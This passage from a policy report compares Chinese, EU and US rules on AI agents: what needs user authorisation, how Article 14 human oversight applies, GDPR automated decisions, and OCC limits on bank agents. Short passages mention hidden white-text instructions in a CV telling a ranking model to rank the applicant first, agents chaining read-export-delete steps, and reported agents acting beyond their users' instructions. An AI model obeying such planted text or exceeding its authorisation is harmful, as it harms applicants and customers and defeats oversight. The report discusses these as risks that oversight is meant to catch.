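| Delete messages permanently | User-only, or user-authorised with a fresh confirmation | The agent should not do it |

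The standard avoids the problem of spending limits by in effect setting the limit at zero. It also covers the club membership, because the user must accept the terms herself. For other unforeseen steps, the agent must inform her and get her consent again whenever it needs new personal data, a wider range of operations or a new system permission. She can still give standing authorisation for everything outside the forbidden group, but she can revoke a permission, and permission given on her phone does not carry over to her tablet.

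These answers have weaknesses. Under the standard, companies should ask again when the scope grows but avoid asking so often that they bother the user, and they must find the balance themselves. The annexes are informative, meaning they illustrate the rules without adding requirements. The drafters were mostly universities, software companies and regional software associations, with no major phone maker among them. A ban on agent payments is also in tension with the interest in payment technology expressed in the Implementation Opinions, and companies that want assistants to shop may well ignore the ban.

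### Newer guides and the industry convention

In June 2026, Xinhua's online arm, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (a state research institute) and other bodies published a voluntary guide for assistant-type agents. It requires human review of high-risk operations, which in financial services include every operation on funds. Under the guide, an agent could prepare a payment for a person to check, whereas the software association would keep agents away from payments altogether.

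The June guide also grades assistants on the strength of their security, from L1 for basic protection to L5 for defences against advanced, persistent attacks. Readers may confuse this scale with points 6 and 11, but a higher level does not entitle an assistant to make more decisions without the user.

The 全国网络安全标准化技术委员会's *人工智能安全治理框架3.0* (2026), or AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, has the most official weight. The national cybersecurity standards committee published it on 14 September under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China. It has one appendix on grading AI risks and another on managing the risks of agents. According to 虎嗅网, the framework covers those risks from an agent's design through its instructions, planning, tool calls and memory to its retirement. 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) reports that it puts more emphasis than earlier versions on matching safeguards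 to the level of risk. That makes its approach closer to point 11 than to point 6.

The framework is guidance, not mandatory law, but companies still have reason to follow it. In 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a state television interview, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng calls it a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies. A company that departs from it should be ready to explain why.

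In August 2026, Hong Kong's privacy commissioner, 私隱專員公署 (2026), published a checklist based on the committee's voluntary July practice guide on deploying and using agents safely. Its first step is to define why the agent collects and processes personal data.

The industry's self-discipline convention, which its founders announced on 4 November at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, is also not binding. Ant Group, whose affiliate runs the payment app Alipay, is one of the founders, according to People's Daily Online's *智能体安全互联有了自律公约* (2026), so the convention could matter for agent payments. The convention calls for better trust systems and interoperability. DoNews' *智能体自律公约发布，跨系统协作重视信任与安全* (2026) argues that trust requires clarity about who may carry out which tasks under which identity. It suggests judging the convention partly by whether users know what they have authorised, a fair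 test that a company could run with a simple survey.

### When the app must also agree

As of early December 2026, no draft regulation appears to have turned the three kinds of decision into legal duties. Of the texts published since May, a 6 November notice from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology probably has the most practical effect on phone assistants. It covers phones, tablets and wearables with preinstalled agents. These devices need a network access licence before they can be sold, so manufacturers cannot treat the notice as optional.

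The notice calls for stronger management of how agents use permissions and carry out tasks, according to Xinhua. National Business Daily's *工信部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026) adds that licence testing must check whether the agent and the device work together properly, and that the manufacturer must report major changes to a licensed device. These checks concern the device and its agent as a whole, so they would not show whether the assistant should have asked before buying the filter.

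The notice does affect whose authorisation counts. Xinhua reports that the ministry wants app developers to declare whether they agree to let agents call their apps. 东方财富网's *智能体终端准入新规落地 端侧AI迈入全链条合规时代* (2026), a reprint from Shanghai Securities News, goes further, saying that developers must authorise such calls with an electronic signature and that an agent may not force access to an app without one. On either account, a shop can refuse to let the assistant call its app even if the customer has authorised it.

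Point 6 mentions only the user's authorisation. Under the software association's standard, third-party apps should not demand additional authorisation that interferes with the user's control. The commentary in 第一财经 also opposes a general rule of "dual authorisation", which would require consent from both user and platform. It traces the idea to court rulings in individual unfair-competition cases and points out that, under such a rule, an agent could break the law by pressing a button that its user could lawfully press herself. It accepts that platforms have a legitimate concern about large-scale automated activity that goes beyond what users authorised. It is safer for a phone maker to obtain both consents, because the ministry, not the software association, controls the licence.

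### Article 24 and decisions about a person

Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law is binding, and it protects people whether or not they use the agent. It concerns automated decision-making, which the law defines as using a computer program to analyse or assess a person's habits, interests, finances, health or credit, and then making a decision.

This article gives people, such as rejected borrowers, the right to an explanation and the right to refuse a purely automated decision. It also forbids companies to use automated decisions to give people unreasonably different prices or other terms. A company that uses such decisions for marketing or to push information to people must offer them either an option that does not depend on their personal characteristics or an easy way to refuse.

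For the filter errand, the ban on unfair prices is the most useful rule. A shop could breach it by charging the user more because its data show that she rarely looks elsewhere. Her assistant's choice between two filters may count as an automated decision, since it draws on her habits. But the choice hardly affects her rights, so she would gain little from the right to refuse such decisions.

A borrower whom the loan agent turns down has much more to gain. Her rights apply whether she or the bank counts as the agent's user, so they cover her even if point 6 does not. They do not guarantee her the loan, because a loan officer may review her case and refuse it again.

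Article 24 does not require a person to approve each decision in advance, but it is less clear on whether the borrower can opt out before the agent decides or only object afterwards. If she can only object afterwards, the bank may let the agent decide every application and have a loan officer review those that borrowers contest. If she can opt out beforehand, the bank needs a way for a loan officer to decide her application from the start. Offering that choice on the application form would satisfy both interpretations, though it would give loan officers some extra work.

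### A design rule or a principle too vague to test

One can read point 6 as a workable design rule that leaves the detail to standards. A product team can list each action with its conditions, assign it to one of the three kinds, and build the confirmation steps that follow. Different teams would sort the clear cases in much the same way. Few people would want to approve every price comparison or have an assistant permanently erase their messages without asking. Detailed rules written in May 2026 might also have soon become outdated, given how quickly these products change. Point 3 of the Implementation Opinions sets out plans for a system of agent standards and supports mandatory ones in fields such as healthcare, transport, media and public security.

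The opposite reading is that the principle is too general for anyone to test compliance. Two companies can classify payment differently and both claim to follow point 6. The voluntary texts do not settle the matter, since the software association's standard and the June guide differ on money. The company also writes the consent screen. If it asks for permission to do "anything needed to complete your tasks", its agent will almost never exceed the user's authorisation, and the user will gain nothing from that limit.

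The sceptical reading is right about the sorting, at least for now, because point 6 gives an inspector no basis for telling a company that it put payment in the wrong category. An inspector can check whether an agent exceeded its authorisation, but only if the company has written the limits down precisely. A 600-yuan order is clearly a breach if the record allows one filter for at most 150 yuan, but if the record only allows "shopping", the inspector can't tell whether the order exceeded the authorisation.

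Point 6 is therefore more useful today for designing agents than for inspecting them. A regulator could change that by publishing a short list of examples of each kind of action, much like the software association's annexes but with legal force. Until then, a phone maker's most cautious choice is to leave payments and permanent deletions to the user, which adds perhaps two taps per errand.

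## Designing human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act bans a few practices outright, such as inferring employees' emotions at work, but otherwise does not list the decisions an AI agent may or may not take. Point 6 of the Chinese opinions, by contrast, sorts decisions into kinds. For high-risk systems, Article 14 of the Act requires oversight "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Whoever builds or uses the agent has to work out what oversight each of its actions needs.

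The Digital Omnibus postponed these duties to December 2027 but did not amend the oversight rules in Article 14, according to the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 on the European Commission's website. A company that buys an agent now and expects to keep it for years can base its plans on the current wording.

### What Article 14 requires of a provider

Under Article 14(1), the provider must design a high-risk system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Good test results from before the sale are not enough to meet this requirement. If an agent answers job applicants overnight and leaves the employer a summary in the morning, the employer learns what happened, but nobody can correct a letter before an applicant reads it.

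Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A company can't reliably judge these risks by its own losses. An employer that wrongly rejects a qualified applicant may lose nothing, because it has plenty of others, but the applicant loses a job and may have suffered discrimination. The aim also covers risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. For instance, the provider of a tool that ranks applicants can foresee that a hurried manager will treat the ranking as the final list.

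Paragraph 3, which contains the proportionality clause, also describes two types of oversight measure. The provider can build measures into the system, where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. In every case, the provider must identify the measures before the system goes on the market, so it can't leave deployers to devise their own oversight.

The Act has no scale for weighing risk, autonomy and context against each other. An agent that sends rejection letters needs closer oversight than one that only drafts them, even if both run on the same model and make the same mistakes, because the sending agent's mistakes reach the applicant directly.

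Paragraph 4 lists what overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". They must understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice when it behaves oddly, and they must be able to interpret its output correctly. (The list also covers automation bias, overriding the output and stopping the system.)

People can misinterpret an agent's output simply because a number is poorly labelled. Suppose an agent gives an applicant 62 out of 100 because it found 62% of the advertised skills in her CV. A recruiter who takes the score for her chance of succeeding in the job will turn away people who have the skills but described them in other words. The provider can prevent much of this by labelling the score as the share of advertised skills found in the CV and showing which skills the agent did not find.

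### Two people for remote biometric identification

Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

Suppose a football club may lawfully use cameras to find fans it has banned. When the system flags a man at the gate, two people must each compare the images before a steward turns him away. If the second person only countersigns the first one's conclusion, the club has not met the requirement for separate verification. The Act's preamble allows the two people to come from different organisations and allows one of them to be the system's operator. The rule does not cover checks that someone is who they claim to be, such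 as unlocking a phone by face.

Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum are exempt from the two-person check, but only where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A police force can't waive the check on its own. Even so, the exemption covers fields where a false match can do the most harm, since it may lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

Article 14 prescribes a human in the loop only for remote biometric identification, where at least two people must generally confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. For every other high-risk system, the provider and deployer have to justify the oversight arrangement they choose.

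### The people a deployer must assign

Article 14 mainly governs how the provider designs the system. Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions for use and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

A recruiter may be competent to judge applicants but lack the training to know that the agent handles foreign diplomas badly. A recruiter with both competence and training may still lack authority, if they need a manager's consent to depart from the agent's ranking. Support includes enough time to do the work, so an employer that gives even a well-qualified recruiter 200 applications to check in one morning has not provided it.

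The Act requires deployers to assign oversight to individual people, so naming only the HR department is a weak answer if an inspector asks who was responsible on a given day. Within that limit, Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their staff. It also requires employers to inform workers' representatives and affected workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace. Deployers must also tell people when such a system makes or assists decisions about them.

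### An agent that screens job applicants

Annex III lists recruitment as a high-risk purpose. Suppose the imaginary bank buys an agent from a software company to help fill ten branch adviser jobs, and 400 people apply. The agent reads the applications, writes to people whose certificates are missing, scores everyone against the job description and proposes a shortlist. It could also send the rejections.

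The provider's simplest safeguard is often to leave a tool out. If the agent can search the web, it may find an applicant's religion or pregnancy on social media, and someone at the bank will have to watch for this. Removing the search tool leaves the bank much less to watch. For the remaining tools, the provider has to decide what to build in and what to put in the instructions for use, which must describe the oversight measures. The table shows one reasonable set of choices, none of which the Act prescribes.

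| Step | What the provider builds in | What the instructions cover | Whom the bank assigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a missing certificate | Fixed wording and a limit on reminders | When to telephone instead | An assistant who checks a daily sample |
| Score an application | A link from each score to the passages behind it | What the score measures and where it is less accurate | A recruiter who knows the adviser's job |
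| Propose a shortlist | A view that also shows applicants just below the cut | How many low-scored applications to read | The same recruiter, with time set aside |
| Reject an applicant | A block on the letter until a person confirms it | What the reviewer must read first | A recruiter who may depart from the ranking |

The columns depend on each other. If the instructions require a qualified recruiter to review every result but the screen shows only a number, the bank cannot comply, and the provider's design is at fault. The instructions may instead require someone to read every low-scored application, even though the bank bought the agent to avoid that work. The bank must then find the staff or buy something else, because Article 26 does not let it skip an inconvenient measure.

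The roles can also change. Suppose a manager at the bank uses a general office agent to rank job applicants. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, whether the agent is high-risk depends on its intended purpose as the provider presents it. A provider that markets an agent for almost anything can't avoid that classification by excluding recruitment in its terms of service, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026).

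But if the provider consistently excluded recruitment, the bank has changed the agent's purpose and may take on the provider's obligations. It would then have to design the safeguards and write the instructions for an agent whose inner workings it hardly knows. Blocking recruitment tasks in the office agent's settings would avoid this with much less work.

### How the Spanish supervisor sets the level of oversight

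Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), has published a guide to Article 14 with more specific advice. The guide grew out of a pilot in which companies tested how to comply with the Act. It is not binding, and AESIA plans to update it as standards and EU guidelines appear.

AESIA starts from the principle of a "human in command", meaning that people always keep ultimate responsibility for the system and its critical decisions. The deployer chooses between a human in the loop and a human on the loop, who reviews actions afterwards and can reverse them. The provider supplies the technical means for either. AESIA usually recommends a human in the loop for high-risk uses. It advises against a human on the loop because harm to fundamental rights may be hard to reverse.

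This advice is stricter than Article 14 and can't be applied literally to an agent. AESIA defines human-in-the-loop oversight as human intervention in every action, and concedes that high volumes often make this impossible. The recruitment agent might make several thousand tool calls to process 400 applications, and nobody would learn much from approving every request to open a file. The bank can keep to the purpose of the advice by requiring approval for each decision about an applicant instead of each tool call.

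AESIA recommends helping people interpret a system's output with counterfactuals, which show what would have changed the result. The agent might show the recruiter that an applicant who scored 62 points would have scored 78 with a certificate in mortgage advice. The provider should get that figure by rescoring the application with the certificate added, because a language model asked to explain its own score can produce a plausible reason that did not affect the score.

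AESIA also suggests a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces wrong results to test whether the deployer's staff notice. The bank might give its recruiters a test batch in which the agent has ranked an obviously unqualified person first. AESIA would allow this only in a test environment, since a planted error in live use could harm a real applicant.

The guide ends with a list of 32 documents. The deployer documents its choice between human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop oversight by recording the level of autonomy and the corresponding procedure, and the provider supplies manuals for the controls. Many of the other entries refer to separate guides on subjects such as risk management and data. The two worked examples are a system that proposes social aid for families and an insulin pump that proposes doses. In both, a person validates one proposal at a time, so the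 examples offer little help with overseeing an agent that chooses its own steps.

### Decisions by machine alone under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to the bank's recruitment, whether or not a system is high-risk. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention.

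The three exceptions are automated decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. If a company relies on the contract or consent exception, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Consent is a weak basis in recruitment because an applicant who fears she will not get the job if she refuses does not consent freely.

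The AI Act and the GDPR apply different tests. Suppose the agent sends 360 rejections overnight, and a recruiter can reinstate anyone in the morning. The bank might try to defend this under Article 14 of the AI Act because a person can reverse each rejection. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, however, each rejection was a solely automated decision when the agent sent it, so the bank needs an exception for it.

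Guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 require a human reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, so a token approval is not enough. A Dutch court applied a similar test when four Uber drivers contested the deactivation of their accounts for suspected fraud. For three of them, it found that Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention (Turki, 2026, *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*). Uber had not heard the drivers or shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the automated result.

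### When a score counts as a decision

A company may argue that its system only calculates a score and that someone else makes the decision. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this argument in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, the German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score, it explained the method only in outline, citing trade secrecy, and argued that its customers made the decisions.

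The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency would owe people nothing under Article 22 because it had not made the decision, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a company must comply with it even if nobody objects.

The ruling does not specify how strongly a lender must rely on a score for the score to count as a decision. The case was easy because the German court that referred it had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal. A lender that used the score as one of several factors and often departed from it would have a better argument that the score was not a decision, but nobody can yet say how often it would have to depart from it.

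The recruitment agent raises the same problem inside one company. If a recruiter reads only the 40 highest-ranked applications, the other 360 applicants are rejected because of their scores. The bank could not credibly describe those scores as advice to the recruiter, who never considered these applicants. To avoid a solely automated rejection, someone has to look at the low-scored applications and be really able to change the result.

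The bank can check its human oversight by counting how often recruiters move candidates up from below the cutoff. If this never happens in a year, either the agent is remarkably good or the recruiters are accepting its ranking without judging the candidates themselves.

### The proposed change to Article 22

The bank might instead argue that automated rejection is necessary to conclude contracts with the people it hires. At present, this argument depends partly on whether a person could do the job equally well. A recruiter who spent five minutes on each application could read all 400 in about 33 hours, so the bank would struggle to show necessity. The 2018 guidelines say that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need an automated first sift.

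In November 2025 the Commission proposed changing this test in a second Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR and other data laws. Under the proposal, a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. If several automated methods were equally effective, the company should use the least intrusive one. The Commission also proposed rewording the right not to be subject to automated decisions as a statement of when companies may make them.

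Campaigners object to both changes. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warns that they could make automated decisions the default in employment and credit. A study for the European Trade Union Institute, which Turki describes, applied the proposal to the Uber case and concluded that Uber could have argued that automated fraud detection was necessary for its contracts with drivers, even though its staff could have made the decisions.

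The member states have resisted part of the proposal. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a compromise text from their negotiations in the Council that appeared to drop the change to the structure of Article 22. The later draft of 22 June, in the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), keeps the right not to be subject to automated decisions. But it also keeps the point that matters most to the bank, that automation is not ruled out just because a human could make the decision.

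Under that wording, an employer would still have to show that the automated decision was necessary for the contract, and rejected applicants could still demand that a person step in. The reform would therefore weaken one of the applicants' arguments without removing their right to a review. Applicants might have more trouble finding evidence, because under the Commission's version, Turki reports, an employer could resist a request for personal data on the ground that the person wanted it for an employment dispute.

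The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed position on 21 October. White's summary in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* covers personal data, AI training and cookies but does not mention Article 22. Companies should therefore check the agreed text before relying on the June wording. Negotiations can begin once Parliament has a position, which Rudl (2026) expects in February in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. The present Article 22 applies until the two sides adopt a final text.

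### Whether the Act fits agents

The AI Act assumes that a provider can state a system's intended purpose and test the system for that purpose before sale. This works fairly well for a program that scores applications. But an agent chooses its tools and the order of its steps while it works, so the provider cannot test every sequence in advance.

*Article 14 at runtime*, a post on a discussion site hosted by the European Commission, argues that companies must show oversight of each action an agent takes. Its example is an agent that is allowed to read, export and delete data. Each action can look harmless, but together they form a typical sequence for stealing data and removing the traces. Approving the model before deployment would not reveal that sequence.

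The post proposes a layer of software that reviews every consequential action, then permits it, refuses it or passes it to a person, and records the reason. The software would also estimate how uncertain its judgement is. A risk score of 0.4 is less certain if the plausible range is 0.15 to 0.85 than if it is 0.35 to 0.45, and with the wider range a cautious company would ask a person to look. The post also recommends an open-source tool that does this kind of work, which is a reason to treat its account of what the law requires with some care.

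In the discussion below the post, Remy Wehrung replies that the trouble starts earlier, when somebody gives the agent permission to read, export and delete, and that this person should have to justify the combination. He also worries that constant checks amount to permanent suspicion, and points out that regulators don't supervise banks by reviewing every employee's keystrokes. Henri Sirkkavaara, who defends the post, answers that banks do score every transaction automatically and send a small fraction to staff. He adds that an outsider can't check a company's reasons for granting permissions without seeing what the agent did with them.

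Sirkkavaara's point is stronger where outsiders can influence the agent. An applicant could hide a line in white type in her CV telling the model to rank her first. Even if the provider had designed the permissions sensibly and the bank had approved them, the ranking would be wrong, and only a check on the agent's work would catch it. By May, Wehrung had come to describe design and runtime checks as layers that depend on each other, and Sirkkavaara agreed.

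Another reply to the critics is that Article 14 already ties oversight to the level of autonomy. The Act therefore needs no amendment to require closer supervision of an agent that chooses its own steps than of a program that only scores. The draft guidelines apply similar reasoning to classification. According to datalawgy, they treat a system of several agents or modules as a whole, so a provider can't exempt the module that reads CVs if the whole system materially influences who gets the job.

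This answer is right about the principle, but it also counts against the post's strongest claim. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system while it is in use, but it does not require a separate decision and record for each action. On a sensible reading, bank staff would check every rejection the recruitment agent makes and every message it sends outside the bank, and would rely on restricted permissions when it only reads a file.

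But the proportionality clause provides no way to test that reading. One provider might hold only rejections for approval and another might hold every email, and both could call their oversight commensurate. The uncertainty matters more because providers of recruitment and credit systems carry out the assessment before sale themselves. The post is mistaken that deployers of these systems will have to justify their arrangements to a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses products before sale. An outsider may first examine the oversight only after something has gone wrong.

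### What the standards would settle

Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. These are technical standards that the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Companies do not have to follow them, but once a standard is listed in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that complies with it is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

The draft standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, prEN 18229-1, was still under development in December 2025, according to AESIA. The lack of standards and guidance was also a large part of the case for postponing the high-risk duties. More than 110 EU-based businesses lobbied for a two-year pause (Duball, 2026, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*). In January 2026 Renate Nikolay, a senior Commission official, told members of Parliament that the delay would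 give more time to work on the standards and guidance.

A finished standard may still not settle the dispute about agents. *Article 14 at runtime* suggests that the current work concentrates on models and asks whether anyone knows of a standard for checking individual actions, but none of the replies names one. A provider that wants to sell a recruitment agent before the Official Journal lists a suitable standard will have to write its own justification for each approval step and each step it lets the agent take alone.

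## Setting permitted uses under US bank supervision

A bank under OCC supervision decides for itself what its agent may do. The OCC framework gives examiners a way to review the limits a bank has chosen, starting with the agent's purpose and the harm it could cause. Unlike point 6 of the Chinese opinions, the framework does not reserve any decisions for people. It also sets no design duties like those in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act.

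### The purpose and the permitted use

The framework has sixteen components, which the OCC groups into six pillars: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. Newsroom America reports that examiners are to tailor their work to the materiality of each use and, at community banks, to the bank's size and complexity. At the imaginary bank, an examiner would probably look at the loan agent long before an assistant that books meeting rooms.

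The first component concerns the agent's purpose and permitted use. A bank may document these before deployment and again after a material change, according to Morrison Foerster. The record may also cover what the agent is not designed to do, and who or what may invoke it. The loan agent's record could look like this:

| Item | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Answer borrowers' questions, collect documents, move repayment dates, refund late fees, decide consumer loans of up to $10,000 |
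| Outside its purpose | Business loans, debt collection, investment advice |
| Who or what may invoke it | Borrowers who have logged in, and loan officers; no other agent |
| Data and systems | The borrower's own loan record, payslips and credit score |
| Actions | Refunds of up to $40, once a year per customer; date changes of up to 14 days |
| Human review | Every refusal and every disputed fee |
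| Suspension | When refunds pass $5,000 in an hour |

The entry on who may invoke the agent matters because agents increasingly call one another. Suppose the marketing department's new agent asks the loan agent which borrowers have recently had a pay rise. The request comes from inside the bank, and both agents may have valid access rights. Without this entry, staff may not notice that the bank never meant to allow this use.

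An examiner can also test the exclusions by having the bank's staff submit a business loan application in a test environment and seeing whether the agent declines to handle it. If the agent starts to assess the application, the bank's systems do not enforce its written limit. An examiner cannot test a record that only describes the agent as "supporting customers with their lending needs", since almost any action would fit that description.

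The bank's inventory of agents may link these limits to each agent's owner, the origin of its model and data, its autonomy, and how it is monitored. When a supplier replaces a model, staff can then find every agent that uses it and check whether its record is still accurate. A change in settings can also be material, even if the technology stays the same. For example, raising the refund limit from $40 to $400 changes one number in a settings file but could make each mistaken refund ten times as expensive.

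With such a record, an examiner can check the agent's behaviour against the bank's own limits, and managers will find it hard to claim they intended a $400 refund.

### Three criteria for classifying risk

Under the framework, a bank may classify the risk of a use by its potential consequences, the transfer of agency and the degree of human oversight, rather than by how sophisticated the technology is. Potential consequences are the harm that could follow if the agent fails or someone misuses it. Transfer of agency is best understood as how much the bank lets the system decide and do. Human oversight depends on how closely people check the work and whether they can step in.

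The OCC contrasts a simple agent that can start transactions with a sophisticated model that only helps with drafts. The contrast shows why technical sophistication is a poor guide to risk. Suppose a bank writes a ten-line program that refunds a $40 late fee whenever the payment system reports an outage. One night the system reports an outage that never happened, and the program refunds all 50,000 customers who have a late fee on their account, costing the bank $2 million before anyone arrives at work. A far more capable model that drafts memos on lending policy can make mistakes on every page, but somebody has to read a memo and act on it before the bank loses anything.

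The three criteria also cover systems that a bank might overlook if it scrutinized only models. The refund program, for example, would not count as a model under SR 26-2, the shared guidance on model risk, because it is not a complex quantitative method.

The OCC sensibly writes only that the simple agent "could present greater risk". If loan officers send out a model's draft refusals without reading them, the model's output in practice determines who gets a loan. An examiner therefore must check how staff use a tool before accepting the bank's description of it.

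Morrison Foerster lists other factors a bank may consider, including reversibility, data sensitivity, the scope of the agent's permissions and its dependence on other systems. These factors vary between actions, so a single rating for the whole loan agent would hide much of that variation.

| Action | What could go wrong | Can the bank reverse it? | Transfer of agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a fee | The borrower misses a deadline | Usually, by waiving the charge | Limited |
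| Move a repayment date | The loan appears overdue | Yes, by correcting the record | High |
| Refund $40 | A small loss, or a large one if the error repeats | Yes, but it must charge customers again | High |
| Draft a refusal for a loan officer | The officer adopts a bad reason | Yes, until the letter goes out | Limited, if the officer reads it |
| Refuse a loan | The borrower loses a purchase or suffers discrimination | Only partly, as she may have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate | High |

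The scope of an agent's permissions can change its rating considerably. In the earlier example, the loan agent had a written refund limit of $40, but its payment account could post refunds of any size. A bank that rates the agent by the $40 limit underestimates the damage the agent could do. Until the control program enforces that limit, it is safer to base the rating on what the payment account allows.

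The third criterion also lets a bank lower an agent's rating by adding a person who approves its work, even if that person approves everything without looking and the agent remains just as dangerous. The EU avoids this problem for its high-risk class because, under the Commission's draft guidelines, adding a human reviewer does not remove a system's high-risk status. The American approach takes better account of how a bank uses an agent, but it relies more on examiners to be sceptical.

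Banks already commonly rate a risk twice, once before counting their controls and once after. If a bank records both ratings for loan refusals proposed by an AI agent, an examiner can see how much of the reduction in risk depends on the loan officers who review them. If the officers accepted all 2,000 refusals the agent proposed last quarter, the examiner would have good reason to ask whether the second rating should be as high as the first.

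### From a risk rating to a limit

The framework ends with an example of how to define risk tiers and sort uses into them, but a bank can use its own scale. Under the framework's overarching principle, uses with more serious consequences may warrant tighter limits on autonomy, more direct human oversight and more independent validation.

A high rating can therefore lead a bank to rewrite the permitted use. If the bank puts loan refusals in its top tier, it may withdraw the agent's authority to refuse loans and let the agent only draft the refusal letters. The bank would then rate the new arrangement, which transfers less agency to the agent.

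A bank that builds its own risk scale can underestimate a serious risk if it averages the scores. Suppose it scores each action from 1 to 3 for consequences, data sensitivity, explainability and dependence on other systems. A payment to an outside account might score 3 for consequences and 1 for everything else. The average is only 1.5, although a single wrong payment could be very expensive. The bank could avoid this by setting each action's tier at least as high as its score for consequences.

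Banks do not have to set a separate risk appetite for AI, meaning the amount of AI risk their board is willing to accept, though Morrison Foerster notes that a board may do so. Examiners do not treat AI as a separate category of risk, so a bad loan the agent approves counts as a credit risk and a mistaken refund as an operational risk.

This spares banks a second set of reports, but it can hide a common cause of problems. If thirty agents use the same supplier's model, one faulty update could disrupt lending, payments and customer service at once, while each department sees only its own problems. The framework does not require banks to add up their AI risk, but it suggests looking at how that risk passes from one category to another, and a bank's internal reports may include such concentrations.

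### Agents that customers bring to the bank

Bank customers have started to use their own agents to access their accounts. The OCC framework deals with outside agents under operational resilience. Morrison Foerster reports that a bank's arrangements for detecting, containing and recovering from failures may also cover outside agents that interact with the bank through its channels.

Several large banks had already restricted such agents by the time the framework came out. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in October that banks were finding third-party agents in customers' accounts, usually because customers had given the agents their usernames and passwords. Most banks require customers to log in themselves, so an agent's login breaks their guidelines even when the customer consents. Morgan Stanley has begun to block these agents, and JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi are restricting them.

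The banks' main difficulty is identifying agents and establishing whether customers have authorised them. One executive told Mills that the bank struggled to distinguish authorised agents from those that had gained access without permission. In either case, the bank may see only a valid login followed by a payment. Some agents have also contacted banks' call centres.

The claim that some agents appeared to act independently of their users' instructions comes from unnamed sources. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not observed rogue agents on its platforms, and EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately verify the reported detections. The case for restrictions does not depend on this claim, because a shared password typically gives an agent every permission the customer has online,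 even if she only wanted it to check her balance.

Most banks are moving towards giving agents read-only access, which budgeting apps such as Quicken already have. An agent with this access can warn a customer that her rent will overdraw her account, but it cannot move money to prevent the overdraft. Banks can easily enforce this limit through their own systems, but it rules out much of what customers want agents to do. Executives told Mills that they recognised the demand but considered a more permissive approach too risky for now.

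Banks may also have commercial reasons to keep outside agents away. Beliūnas (2026) reports in *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers* that large banks have built their own agents and are negotiating to charge outside agents for access. He adds that from 24 November Wells Fargo would treat an agent's actions as the customer's own.

Such a term matters most when an agent makes a mistake. Suppose a customer asks her agent to pay a $90 electricity bill and it pays $900. Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic payments, limits consumers' losses from unauthorised transfers. But under its official commentary, a customer who lets a relative use her card is fully liable if the relative exceeds the authority she gave, until she tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. A bank can argue that the same applies to an agent, but it is less clear whether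 software, or the company behind it, counts as the "person" to whom she gave access. The bank cannot settle this through its terms alone, because customers cannot waive their rights under the underlying statute.

With these restrictions, American banks are in much the same position as Chinese app developers under the industry ministry's November notice. In both countries, a customer's authorisation may not be enough if the business refuses to deal with the agent.

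### State-chartered banks and brokerage firms

States supervise about 79% of US banks by number, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). The four largest banks, however, have national charters. In September 2026 the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, the state supervisors' umbrella group, published a guide with questions examiners may ask, documents they may request and risk tiers they may use.

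Both guides include risk tiers and leave room for judgement. A bank can also use the state guide's questions and document lists to decide what to prepare. For its loan agent, a state-chartered bank could reasonably assemble the purpose record, the risk rating and the reasons for it, and the name of the person responsible.

Federal examiners were asking for similar information in routine examinations before the OCC published its framework. The Daily Record (2026) reported in June that they wanted banks to map their use of AI in lending, customer identity checks and sanctions screening. They also asked how banks used vendors and whether they had "kill switches" to shut a system down. A bank therefore needs an up-to-date inventory of its agents, whatever its charter.

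The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body that works under the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees brokerage firms. In its annual oversight report of December 2025, FINRA warned that agents might act without human validation and approval, or beyond the user's "actual or intended scope and authority". It suggested that firms consider where to have a human oversee an agent, how to track what the agent does and how to restrict its actions.

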